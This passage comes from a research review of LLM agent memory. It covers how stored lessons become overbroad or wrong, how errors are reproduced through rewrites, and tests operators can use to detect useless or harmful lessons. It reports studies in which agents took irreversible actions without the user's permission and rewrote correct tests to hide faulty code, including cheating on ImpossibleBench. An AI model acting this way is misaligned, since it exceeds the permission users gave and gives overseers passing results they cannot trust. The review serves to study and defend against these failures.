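Such an error can come from how a memory is written or how it is read. Liang and colleagues distinguish the situations to which the original exchange really applies from those that the note covers as worded. If the agent acts wrongly in a situation that the note covers but the exchange doesn't apply to, the note was written too broadly. If it acts wrongly in a situation that even the note doesn't cover, it has read the note too broadly. A full transcript adds no claims of its own, so any harm from it comes from the reading.

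The notes were usually too broad. A language model rated 599 of them on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. It rated 93% as broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. Some of these ratings are disputable, because a user who says "you don't need to keep asking me" may well mean more than one deletion, though few people would take it to cover a million-dollar payment.

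Across 300 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in less than 1% of trials without memory. With their own notes, they did so in 35% to 81% of trials, depending on the model and the type of task, even though their instructions told them to be careful with irreversible actions. The effect carried over from coding tasks to everyday matters such as housing and medical care. The models also skipped safety checks that would not have bothered the user.

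Other models were less affected. These are the rates of unsafe action in 100 everyday scenarios where the agent should have asked the user first:

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
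| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

The transcript column isolates the reading problem, which was substantial for three of the five models. Overbroad writing may not fully explain the rest of the rise with notes. Notes that the rater placed at level 2 or below, on a scale from 0 to 4, still led to unsafe actions in 79% of trials, compared with 86% for notes at level 4. GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower notes than the Claude models, but its notes also raised its rate of unsafe actions. The form of a note may therefore matter as much as its scope. A model could be more likely to follow a short instruction in a memory file than the same words in an old conversation.

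Wording a lesson's conditions carefully removes one source of error, but the lesson may still mislead because an agent can ignore the conditions. Liang and colleagues conclude that anyone checking a memory has to read it and also test what agents do with it.

### A sound repair in the wrong place

The confirmation trials bear only indirectly on procedures learned from results, because they involved a user's permission rather than a lesson about what works. Another experiment in *The Memory Trap* bears on such procedures more directly. Agents repaired small software projects in which the code was correct and locked, but a test still expected the code's old behaviour, so the right repair was to update the test. After ten such sessions, the agents' notes often contained a procedure like "when a test disagrees, update the test".

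The agents then worked on 50 projects in which the code was wrong and the test was right. In one, a permission check gave administrator rights to any unknown role. The agent could not edit the code, so it should have left the failing test alone and reported the problem. Liang and colleagues counted how often it changed the test so that the fault no longer showed:

| Model | No memory | Transcripts | Agent's own notes |
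|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

In 79% of the altered tests, the agent had replaced the correct expected value with the faulty one, the same edit that had been right in the earlier projects.

This is a clear case of a misgeneralized procedure. The repair had worked, and the agents could see the reason for it in the project history, which showed that the code had been changed on purpose. Transcripts of the same sessions did not raise the rate for any model except Sonnet 4.6. The transcripts still contained the evidence that the tests were out of date, which a short procedure could easily omit. A single session raised the rate above 50% for Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. For Opus 4.8, the rate was 41%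 after ten sessions and 18% after fifteen, perhaps because the agent kept rewriting its notes, but each figure comes from only six series of sessions.

Stored notes can increase cheating more in a stronger model than in a weaker one. On ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, agents can pass only by cheating. Notes from the repair sessions raised the cheating rate by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and by 45 points for Opus 4.8, from 29% to 74%. For Fable 5, the strongest model in the experiment, the rate rose only from 18% to 19%.

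Liang and colleagues chose only later tasks that fell outside the memory's scope, so their figures show how badly agents can go wrong but not how often they do. The agent also received its note automatically at the start of each task. A system that retrieves lessons by similarity might never have supplied a note about deleting files for a task about payments, but it would probably have supplied the note about repairing tests, because the new projects looked almost the same as the old ones.

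### Lessons from runs that failed

The memories in these experiments mostly came from successful work. The agents in *The Memory Trap* had finished their chores, and the arithmetic examples had correct solutions. The results therefore apply to agent memory in general, and they suggest that lessons can mislead even when they don't come from failures.

Only *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* directly compares lessons from failed and successful runs. In the crafting and science tasks, the researchers built one memory from successful runs, one from failed runs and one from both. Agents scored higher with lessons from failures than with lessons from successes, and highest with both. But when the lessons had no links to the original runs, agents failed more previously solved tasks with lessons from failures alone than with either of the other memories. This regression rate was 9.3% in crafting and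 9.4% in science. Adding the links reduced it to 7.1% and 8.9%.

This fits the idea that failures are informative but hard to interpret. The rerun figure of 9.7% is an average over all eight sets of test tasks, so it does not show how much of the Regression in these two settings was due to chance. The half-point improvement in the science tasks is also too small to mean much.

The lessons came from a writer that had to explain why a run failed, and a mistaken explanation gives a false lesson. A writer that instead looks for parts that went well would typically err by crediting a step that did nothing, and this comparison was not designed to detect that error. None of the four studies took a successful stretch from a failed run, stored it as a lesson and measured whether its steps were needed.

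The software repairs suggest one way such a memory could go wrong. When an agent rewrites a correct test to match faulty code, the test passes. A memory writer that looks for local successes could record that pass as a success, even if the fault in the code made the whole run fail. The next agent would then find the same repair in its memory with one more recorded success.

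## What happens to a wrong lesson as memory is updated

The memory writer can correct or delete a wrong lesson if new runs contradict it. But the lesson also influences those runs, and a language model can add new mistakes each time it edits the memory. Many systems also regularly rewrite runs and older lessons into fewer, more general lessons, which researchers call consolidation.

### Worse lessons from correct solutions

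Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested consolidation on material that contained no mistakes. They used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. They picked 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, gave the model the correct solutions and had it write lessons from them. The model then tried the same puzzles again with the lessons in its prompt.

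When the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it solved 18 of the 19. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle and went through the set ten times, it solved only 10, or 53%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles GPT-5.4 failed, while the introduction gives 46%. The counts agree with the introduction, so the abstract seems to have swapped successes and failures.)

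Repeating the experiment ten times gave a smaller contrast. Accuracy averaged 70.0% with one-pass lessons and 55.8% with repeated updates, so one-pass lessons did not reliably keep accuracy near 100%. Some of the drop in both conditions is probably chance, because a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time. The 14-point gap is therefore a better measure of the damage from repeated updates than the full drop from 100%.

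Zhang and colleagues also assembled 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory:

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| Lessons after one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

A puzzle that the model solves half the time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of going unsolved in ten runs, so bad luck can't explain 11 unsolved puzzles. Average accuracy barely fell after one round because the model now solved the other 22 puzzles about 83% of the time. So the early lessons helped with most puzzles but kept the model from solving a third of them. Nine more rounds didn't restore its ability to solve those 11, and they erased most of its gain on the other 22.

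Prompt length does not explain the decline. When the researchers padded prompts with unrelated puzzles, from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than four points.

They then let newer models manage their own memory through OpenCode, a general coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete entries as it liked. Each model's accuracy on 50 test puzzles rose, peaked within the first 128 steps and then fell:

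| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best point is the highest of several noisy measurements, so measuring from it exaggerates the decline. GPT-5.5 at its best solved only one more puzzle than it did without memory. Comparing the last column with the first is safer. Two models ended up solving five fewer puzzles, one solved four more and one solved the same number, so on balance the memories did not help after 400 steps of experience.

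### Three ways a rewrite goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to three mechanisms. One is misgrouping. The puzzles came in six types, and a model that had to consolidate its memory after every eight puzzles often merged different types into one lesson. *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Dylan Zhang's web page about the study, shows a lesson for puzzles about objects inside a frame that also includes steps from two other types, matching shapes and copying a marker's colour. When the model was free to keep the original examples, it eventually built a store that covered all six types, but only after 568 puzzles.

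A lesson can also become wrong when an update drops the conditions under which it applies. In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, one lesson recommended a lighter, a fire or an oven for changing the state of a substance, although some change-of-state tasks require cooling. Over a series of 15 tasks, an agent whose memory combined all the tasks so far ended 203 points behind one whose memory came from the current task alone. Overgeneral lessons, as labelled by a language model, accumulated about five times as fast in the combined memory.

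The third is narrow input. When the model kept consolidating puzzles of one type, its accuracy held steady on those exact puzzles but collapsed on slight variations of them. One lesson for recolouring the largest object at first named size as the property to compare. Fifty rounds later, it referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute".

These mechanisms mostly create false or misgeneralized lessons, and all of them can do so without a lucky success. They could also make an existing superstition worse. In the login example, a few rewrites might turn "clear the cache before logging in" into "clear the cache when something fails", which would spread a useless step to tasks that have no login.

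Zhang and colleagues restricted what the memory writer could see or change to find out which part of an update causes the damage. GPT-5.4 processed one puzzle at a time for 400 steps. Its accuracy without memory was 38.6%.

| Rule for updating the memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons freely | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add or delete whole lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 64.0% |
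| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the correct solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

They call rewriting the most damaging component. Forbidding rewriting while still allowing deletion raised accuracy by 21 points, but hiding earlier lessons from a writer that could only add new ones raised it by 20. Rewriting lessons and showing the writer earlier ones therefore look about equally harmful here. Hiding earlier lessons did not help when the writer received eight puzzles at a time. A poor lesson seems to make later ones worse, at least when updates are small and frequent.

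Larger batches also gave better lessons, though they were still worse than the original solutions. This agrees with Zollo's explanation that manuals helped banks because people compared many cases while writing them.

### Rules that can return after deletion

Deleting a bad lesson can immediately improve an agent's performance. Zhang and colleagues examined a memory containing eight procedures for an online shop. The last was to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, with no criteria for what counted as suitable or when to stop. Without that procedure, GPT-5.4-mini turned the page 181 times instead of 421 and completed 14 of 50 purchases correctly instead of 7. GPT-5-mini completed 23 correctly instead of 18. Each figure comes from a single run through the 50 tasks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

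The improvement may not last, according to *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026), which describes a cycle called error reproduction. A stored rule shapes what the agent does, the system saves the resulting run, and the memory writer later reads that run and writes the same rule again. Deleting the rule does not change the runs it shaped or the other lessons the writer has already drawn from them.

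In the login example, suppose an operator deletes the cache lesson after 200 runs. The store still contains 200 records of agents clearing the cache, and in about 140 of them the next login worked. A writer that reads a few of these records could reasonably recommend clearing the cache again.

Wang and colleagues split the chance that one writing session stores another bad lesson in this way into three factors:

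P = q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the writer reads a run in which the agent had a bad lesson in its prompt, α is the chance that it then writes a bad lesson, and η is the chance that the system keeps it. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 1, P is 0.2. With those values fixed and independent sessions, a bad lesson would have an 89% chance of returning within ten sessions. An operator can lower any of the three factors. For example, keeping affected runs away from the writer makes q zero.

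The formula shows that reproduction is possible but not how often it happens. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as bad if agents succeeded at least five percentage points less often when they retrieved it than when they did not. In most of six settings, lessons from runs with a flagged lesson in the prompt were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points.

This is only an association. Hard tasks could produce it even if no lesson were reproduced, because agents fail more often on them whatever they retrieve, and those runs then supply lessons about equally hard tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They do not report how many lessons each group contained, and they did not recalculate the totals from the original logs or delete a rule and count how often it returned.

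### Discarding guidance after each task

Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the runs and their outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the system finds up to five similar runs and either shows them to the agent directly or has a model write guidance from them. The guidance can describe actions that worked, an overall plan or mistakes to avoid, and the system chooses among these options by how well each has done on similar tasks. It discards the guidance when the task ends.

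Across three models and three simulated environments, agents using Anti-Persistence completed an average of 59.9% of new tasks, compared with 53.5% for agents that retrieved only stored runs, 49.0% for those that retrieved only stored lessons, and 49.3% for those that retrieved both. Agents using Anti-Persistence also needed the fewest model calls on average.

Since the method also chooses what kind of guidance to write, those averages don't isolate the effect of throwing it away. A narrower test compared versions that wrote guidance in the same way and then either discarded it or stored it for later tasks:

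| Model and environment | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, online shop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding was better in all four cases, and the weaker model gained by far the most. Error reproduction may not be the reason. In another test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen a set of lessons, then added the approved ones to Anti-Persistence as a fixed layer. Success in the online shop fell from 56% to 44%. A fixed layer cannot take in reproduced errors, so the lessons must have done their harm more directly, perhaps by distracting the agent from better guidance.

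Discarding guidance would not remove the cache habit either, because the 200 runs would remain and the system would write the same advice again for each login. But since the system would write the advice anew each time, the advice could change once the store also contains runs that skip the step.

### Copying from similar runs

Stored runs can pass on mistakes even when no rule has been written down. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that receive the past tasks most similar to the current one as examples. One queries medical records, one plans a car's path and one identifies attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following.

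The correlation alone does not prove copying, since similar tasks often have similar right answers. Xiong and colleagues got better evidence by giving the driving agent the same retrieved examples with the stored paths replaced by correct ones. The agent did better with the corrected examples. When the system stored every run, it fell further behind the corrected version over time, as one would expect if agents copied errors and then stored the copies.

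Filtering the runs made a large difference:

| Runs added to memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond a fixed starting set | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. But the experiments do limit how far the puzzle study's good results for raw records apply, because those records were correct solutions and a deployed agent also stores its mistakes.

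Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting a record once agents had retrieved it several times with poor results. In the 2026 version of *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, they describe the results of later tasks as free labels for the quality of stored records. When the check on those results was accurate, deletion raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks and from 38.9% to 42.7% on medical records. When a language model judged the results, deletion lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%.

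Even an accurate check would probably spare the cache lesson, because seven in ten logins work after an agent follows it.

### A lesson from an unfinished search

A run can also be labeled a success when it achieved nothing. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system in which a language model checks whether the work in each successful run supports its answer. Of 7,937 runs accepted by the automatic grader of the WebArena test websites, the model flagged 412 as lucky. In 345 of those, the agent had given no final answer. The correct answer to some questions is "N/A" because nothing fits the request, and the grader could accept an empty reply from an agent that had stopped early. Two human reviewers checked a sample of the flagged runs and confirmed 86 of the 94 on which they reached a clear verdict.

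An earlier version of Hippo learned from such a success. The task was to list the projects with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed, and the right answer was "N/A". The memory writer, which had access to that answer, stored a lesson to return "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. On three related tasks, agents retrieved the lesson and answered "N/A", although suitable projects existed. They failed all eight attempts at each task.

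The lesson was true as worded, but it gave the answer for one case without the search needed to check whether that case applied. The agents also used it in cases where it didn't apply. In a later version, the lesson was to open their own projects, sort them by stars and check the counts. Agents then succeeded at the same three tasks in all eight attempts.

Song and colleagues changed two things between the versions. They excluded lucky successes from the comparison that produced the lesson, and they stopped showing the writer the reference answer. Either change could have led to the better lesson, and they acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the judge's contribution. The 24 failures all followed from one stored lesson, so they are weaker evidence than 24 independent failures would be.

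Hippo's later results suggest that a memory can improve for longer than the puzzle experiments imply. Hippo makes eight attempts at each task, compares them, and adds or deletes whole lessons without editing the old text. Song and colleagues tested it on a series of programming tasks alongside Ouyang and colleagues' ReasoningBank and the success-only system from *Agent Workflow Memory*. The other two systems improved at first but later did worse than an agent without memory.

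After 400 tasks, Hippo solved 86% of the first 50 when retested on them and 82% of 50 unseen tasks. A version that could only add lessons solved 72% and 66%. Every system got the tasks in the same order, so the gaps might differ with another order. On WebArena, Hippo completed 72.9% of tasks. The add-only version completed 70.1%, a version that could rewrite lessons repeatedly completed 54.6%, and an agent without memory completed 64.2%. Deleting lessons helped and rewriting them freely hurt, as in the puzzle study.

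Like BREW's reruns, Hippo's eight attempts should keep many superstitions out of memory, because at least one agent will almost certainly log in without clearing the cache. But once the cache lesson is in memory, all eight attempts share it, so Hippo can no longer compare attempts with and without it. Hippo also leaves its memory unchanged when all eight attempts succeed for sound reasons, so it may never review a useless but harmless step.

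### Lessons that agents ignore

A wrong lesson does little harm if agents ignore it. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use what is in their memory, across four memory systems, 13 models and nine sets of tasks. They removed stored runs or lessons, scrambled them, or replaced them with irrelevant material, and measured how success changed.

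On most tasks, tampering with stored runs lowered success substantially, but tampering with written lessons usually changed little, even for ReasoningBank, which gives the agent only lessons. Removing ReasoningBank's lessons did lower success, but replacing their words with meaningless symbols often did not, so part of the benefit may come from the format of the prompt, such as the instruction to consider past advice at each step. On factual questions, stored runs often mattered little too, probably because the models could answer from what they already knew.

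This limits some of the harm, but less than it first appears. An agent could follow the cache lesson every time and still get the same score when the lesson was replaced with symbols, because Zhao and colleagues mainly measured success. Averages can also hide lessons that help on some tasks and hurt on others.

Zhao and colleagues found tasks that agents completed without lessons but failed with them. With Qwen3-32B, this happened most often because a lesson drew the agent away from the user's request. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on map tasks, half of these failures occurred because the agent jumped to a conclusion that past patterns suggested, much as Hippo's agents answered "N/A" without finding the projects.

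How closely agents follow a lesson probably depends on how specific it is. Zhao and colleagues describe many of the lessons they tested as vague, whereas the short notes in *The Memory Trap* gave exact instructions and changed agents' behaviour a great deal. Making lessons more specific could therefore make good ones more useful and bad ones more dangerous. Wang and colleagues saw mainly the benefit when they gave Qwen3-Coder-Next specific lessons for 30 tasks in simulated apps. It completed 40% of the tasks with correct lessons, 23% with no lessons and 20% with wrong ones, so the wrong lessons led to only about one more failure than having none.

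If agents mostly follow stored runs, more of the risk comes from those runs. An agent can pick up the habit of clearing the cache before logging in from a run that shows it, and an operator who searches the written lessons for advice about caches will find nothing to delete.

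## Tests for superstitious procedures in agent memory

To find such habits, an operator has to change something, such as a step, a lesson or the environment, and check whether the agent's results change. Researchers already use three tests of this kind: replaying a run without a step, running agents with and without a stored item, and trying a lesson outside its original conditions. Four more are new proposals that borrow parts from published experiments: planting a coincidence, adding sham lessons, removing a step's benefit, and checking whether a deleted lesson comes back.

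### How much a success proves

Before running any test, an operator can work out how strongly the existing record supports a lesson. Suppose ordinary logins succeed 70% of the time, and the lesson is that clearing the cache first raises this to 95%. A successful login after clearing the cache is more likely if the lesson is right than if the step does nothing, by a factor of 0.95/0.70 ≈ 1.36. By Bayes' rule, each such success multiplies the odds in favour of the lesson by that factor, so ten in a row multiply them by (0.95/0.70)¹⁰, or about 21.

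If one in 20 such steps helps, one success raises the probability that this step helps from 5% to 6.7%, and ten successes in a row raise it to about 53%. The failed login that came first is not evidence about whether the step helps, because the agent had not yet cleared the cache and had a 30% chance of failing whether or not clearing it helps.

A failed login after clearing the cache is much stronger evidence than a successful one. The chance of failure is 5% if the lesson is right and 30% if it is useless, so each failure divides the odds that the lesson is right by six and cancels nearly six successes. If the step does nothing, a typical set of ten logins has seven successes and three failures, which together divide the odds by about 25. A short record would therefore usually show that the cache lesson is useless, provided that the operator knows the base rate and the memory keeps the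 failures, since successes alone can only raise the odds.

Many systems rank lessons by their past success rate instead. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, object that this treats a lesson that worked in its only trial much like one that worked in 97 trials out of 100. They represent each lesson's value as a probability distribution, which narrows as evidence accumulates. If all success rates are equally plausible at first, then after one success in one trial there is a 95% chance that the true rate is between 16% and 99%. After 97 successes in 100 trials, that range narrows to about 92% to 99%.

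Even a well-measured success rate includes no comparison with runs that didn't use the lesson. Xu and colleagues therefore also rerun each task, removing each retrieved lesson in turn, but their score combines this comparison with the success of the whole run. If the two are weighted equally, a useless lesson in a run that would have succeeded anyway scores 0.75 out of 1.

### Planting a coincidence

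This proposed test measures how readily a memory writer infers false causes. The operator builds a copy of the login page on which 70% of logins succeed whatever the agent does. Scripted trajectories show an agent failing to log in, doing something irrelevant, trying again and getting in. The memory writer reads each trajectory, and the operator counts how often it stores the irrelevant step as an instruction.

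A writer that reads only one run can at best report what happened and leave the cause open. A writer that reads several runs at once can say more about the cause, so the operator should also give it sets of runs from a platform where the step does help. Otherwise, a writer that never stores anything would get a perfect score.

Carro and colleagues used the same principle when they gave models invented patients and a useless drug, and Nakayashiki did so with tools that succeeded or failed by chance. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to such a test with logs. They showed five models logs from a simple board game and let them switch on safeguards against failures. One safeguard blocked a kind of illegal move. The models switched it on in all 60 runs when the logs contained that move, and never when the logs contained only unremarkable legal moves. But when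 the legal moves included a repeated square, the models switched it on in 15 of 60 runs and cited a violation that had not occurred.

One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of those 15 runs, so the average is weak evidence about any other model. The type of pattern also mattered. Repeated positions, which matter in some real board games, led to invented violations, but three patterns with no such counterpart produced none in 180 runs. An operator should therefore plant plausible steps, such as clearing a cache, as well as arbitrary ones. A writer that ignores an arbitrary step may still accept one that seems plausible given its general knowledge.

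The test is cheap because it needs only calls to the writer. Nakayashiki made about 124,000 writing and reading calls for $543, or less than half a cent each, although the scripted runs were short. A few hundred trajectories are enough to compare two sets of instructions for the writer.

The result can mislead because agents don't always act on what a writer stores. After a chance failure of the better tool, 67% of the lessons by Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool, but fresh sessions of the model never chose it. None of Grok 4.7's lessons named the worse tool, yet its fresh sessions chose it in 10.5% of cases. The operator therefore also has to test how agents read the lessons.

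### Replaying a run without a step

Researchers, including Wen and colleagues, already use replay to test steps in successful runs. Applying it to a fragment of a failed run is new, and requires judging the fragment by its intermediate result. In the login example, the operator restores the state just after the first failed login. Half of the replays clear the cache and log in, and the other half only log in. The difference in login success rate between the two halves measures the effect of clearing the cache.

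If the step raises success from 70% to 95%, 36 replays with it and 36 without have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In an environment without randomness, one replay of each version is enough to show whether the step helps from that state. The main requirement is a copy of the environment that can return to an earlier state. Results from the copy can mislead the operator, for example if the live service slows down under load and the copy doesn't.

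Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*, use a similar check to decide what enters memory. When an action fails, their system proposes up to four small changes and tries each one from a copy of the same state. It scores the results from 0 to 1 and can store a change only if

score of the changed action − score of the original action > 0.05

For example, an agent asked to find people aged at least 18 may write a database query for ages above 18. The system tries the query with 18 included and checks whether the result improves. If it does, the system stores both queries, their results and the condition that the request must include the boundary value.

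Pu and colleagues then measured what the checks added. These are the average gains over the same agent without the system, for two types of agent running on gpt-oss-120b:

| Version | ReAct agent | Reflexion agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stores proposed changes without checking them | +5.2 points | +2.1 points |
| Checks changes during the task but stores nothing | +7.1 points | +3.4 points |
| Checks changes and stores the ones that work | +18.5 points | +8.2 points |

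Checked advice therefore helped far more than unchecked advice, but the exact gains are uncertain because the comparison scores seem quite noisy. For instance, generating extra candidate solutions lowered the ReAct agent's coding score from 48.7 to 38.1.

The method also depends on predictable environments, such as database queries, proofs and program tests. On the login platform, the original action scored 0 because the login failed. A single trial of "clear the cache and log in" would score 1 70% of the time and pass the threshold. To reject the useless step, the system would have to repeat both the plain login and the modified one and compare their average scores.

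### Withholding a lesson at random

When nobody can restore a state, the operator can test a lesson during normal use. Each time the system would give an agent the lesson, it leaves the lesson out with probability one half. The operator then compares the success rates and lengths of runs with and without the lesson. Such randomized experiments are well established, but applying them to one lesson at a time in a working agent is less common.

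In plain retrieval records, lessons are not assigned to tasks at random. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Memory Agent*, score each lesson by the average result of the tasks for which their system retrieved it, and pull the scores of lessons with few retrievals towards a common starting value. The system uses these scores to help choose lessons for questions about images. But a useless lesson would score well if the system mostly retrieved it for easy questions, and a useful one could score badly if the system mostly retrieved it for hard questions.

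The number of runs needed in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Success rates | Runs in each group |
|---|---|
| 95% against 70% | 36 |
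| 70% against 60% | 356 |
| 70% against 65% | 1,377 |

Detecting a ten-point difference thus takes 712 runs altogether, and halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

Judging whole runs makes small effects even harder to find. Suppose half of the agents that log in complete the deployment. A lesson that raises the login rate from 70% to 95% then raises the deployment rate only from 35% to 47.5%, and the number of runs needed per group rises from 36 to 243. Replay is preferable where possible, because the operator can repeat just the login from the same state.

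Withholding a useful lesson also causes some failures. If a lesson raises the success rate by 25 percentage points, leaving it out of 36 runs causes about nine more failures, which may be acceptable in a test deployment but not in one that handles payments.

Finding no difference between the groups does not rule out a small benefit. If both groups have 356 runs and succeed 70% of the time, the data are still consistent with a benefit of up to about seven percentage points. The operator can also consider run length, since clearing the cache adds a step every time, and a few runs are enough to show that. It is reasonable to delete a lesson that definitely adds steps and has no detectable benefit.

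Replay tests the step itself, but withholding the lesson tests only the effect of giving it to the agent. If the agent would clear the cache anyway, runs in both groups will include that step. The operator should therefore also count how many runs in each group clear the cache. If the rates are similar, the lesson has little influence, but the comparison doesn't show whether clearing the cache has any effect.

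### Two lessons that do the same job

A useful lesson can also appear worthless when another lesson contains the same instruction. Suppose lessons A and B in a memory are differently worded instructions to log in with the token. Logins work 95% of the time when the memory contains either lesson or both, and 70% of the time when it contains neither. Withholding only A or only B makes no difference, but an operator who deletes both on that evidence lowers the success rate by 25 percentage points.

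Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, address this by making the value of a memory depend on what else is in the prompt:

credit(m, S) = V(S with m added) − V(S)

Here m is the memory being tested, S is the set of other memories in the prompt, and V is the expected result from the same state. Lesson A has a credit of 25 points when S is empty and zero when S contains B. Comparing the two figures shows that the lessons are duplicates. Averaging over both orders of adding the lessons would give each one 12.5 points and hide the duplication.

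Guo and colleagues restore a state, run the agent with and without the memory, and repeat this with other memories filling anywhere from none to all of the available space. They use the results to train a small model that predicts credit in new situations. When the agent runs, their system adds the memory with the highest predicted credit relative to its length, then scores the remaining memories again. Once A is in the prompt, B's predicted credit should fall to about zero, so the system leaves B out.

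This procedure can miss lessons that work only together. If one lesson gives the token's location and another explains how to use it, each may receive no credit on its own, so the system may never add either.

In 1,041 comparisons from 45 household tasks in ALFWorld, 86.9% of the memories had no measurable effect. Average credit was 0.176 just after a failure and 0.029 at other times. A memory's similarity to the current situation had almost no correlation with its credit (−0.011), although many systems retrieve memories by similarity. With a 500-token memory limit, agents succeeded on 86.6% of new tasks when memories were chosen by predicted credit, compared with 65.7% when they were chosen by keyword search.

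These memories were items from the agent's history within the current task, such as an earlier observation, so the figures don't directly measure lessons from past runs. But they show that a single comparison that finds no effect is weak evidence against a lesson, since a memory may matter only at a few moments. Predicted credit also correlated only weakly with measured credit, with a rank correlation of 0.22.

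### Deletion probes

Deleting a single stored fact can be informative if the operator chooses the question well. In *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) train an agent to keep notes on long conversations and answer questions about them later. For each test question, a model has to confirm that one particular turn of the conversation supplies the answer, and that neither general knowledge nor the remaining turns do. In a check, removing that turn made 98.7% of the answers wrong, compared with 5.2% for ordinary questions.

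The agent's notes overlap more than the conversations do. When Jia and colleagues deleted the note that an answer cited and asked the question again, the answer became wrong in 68% of cases. In most of the other 32%, another note contained the same information, so they give a cited note partial credit if the answer stays right without it. If deleting a note turns a wrong answer into a right one, they penalise the note as misleading.

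Training with these deletion results raised accuracy to 77.5%, compared with 70.2% for a version that used only records of which notes the agent had retrieved and cited. The experiment also suggests an easy first filter, which is to set aside lessons that the system never retrieves and test only the rest. The system had never read 74.6% of the notes, and deleting all of them changed accuracy by 0.1 points. Deleting the 7.2% cited in answers lowered accuracy by 12.4 points.

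One deletion is enough in this setting because the effect is close to 100 percentage points. Jia and colleagues calculate that detecting a 3.9-point effect would take about 340 repetitions, even with a judge that misgrades only 5% of answers. A login is far less predictable than an answer to a well-chosen question, so deleting the cache lesson and trying once would be weak evidence of whether the lesson helps.

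Operators can use a related comparison to test a rewrite of an agent's notes before accepting it. *Learning What to Remember* (Tang, Liu and Sarabi, 2026) describes a method that keeps the notes from before and after each rewrite and has the same model use both versions on the same current and later questions. The difference in results measures the effect of the rewrite, because anything the old notes already contributed cancels out. Training on this measure cut the average length of the notes from 202 to 43 tokens and raised the main score for extracting information from scientific papers from 37.8 to 51.3.

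*HiMPO* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also compares the old and new memory, and holds the latest tool result fixed to avoid blaming a memory that accurately recorded false information from a search tool. An operator could apply the same idea to a rewrite that extends the cache lesson to other tasks. The number of unnecessary cache clearings would change, even though success might not.

### Adding a sham lesson

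An agent may do better with a lesson than without one for reasons unrelated to the lesson's advice. The lesson could make the agent more careful, or its wording could remind the agent that logins sometimes fail. Medical trials control for similar effects with a placebo. The equivalent proposed here is a sham lesson that matches the real one in title format, length, tone and position in the prompt, but recommends a useless step, such as opening the help page before logging in.

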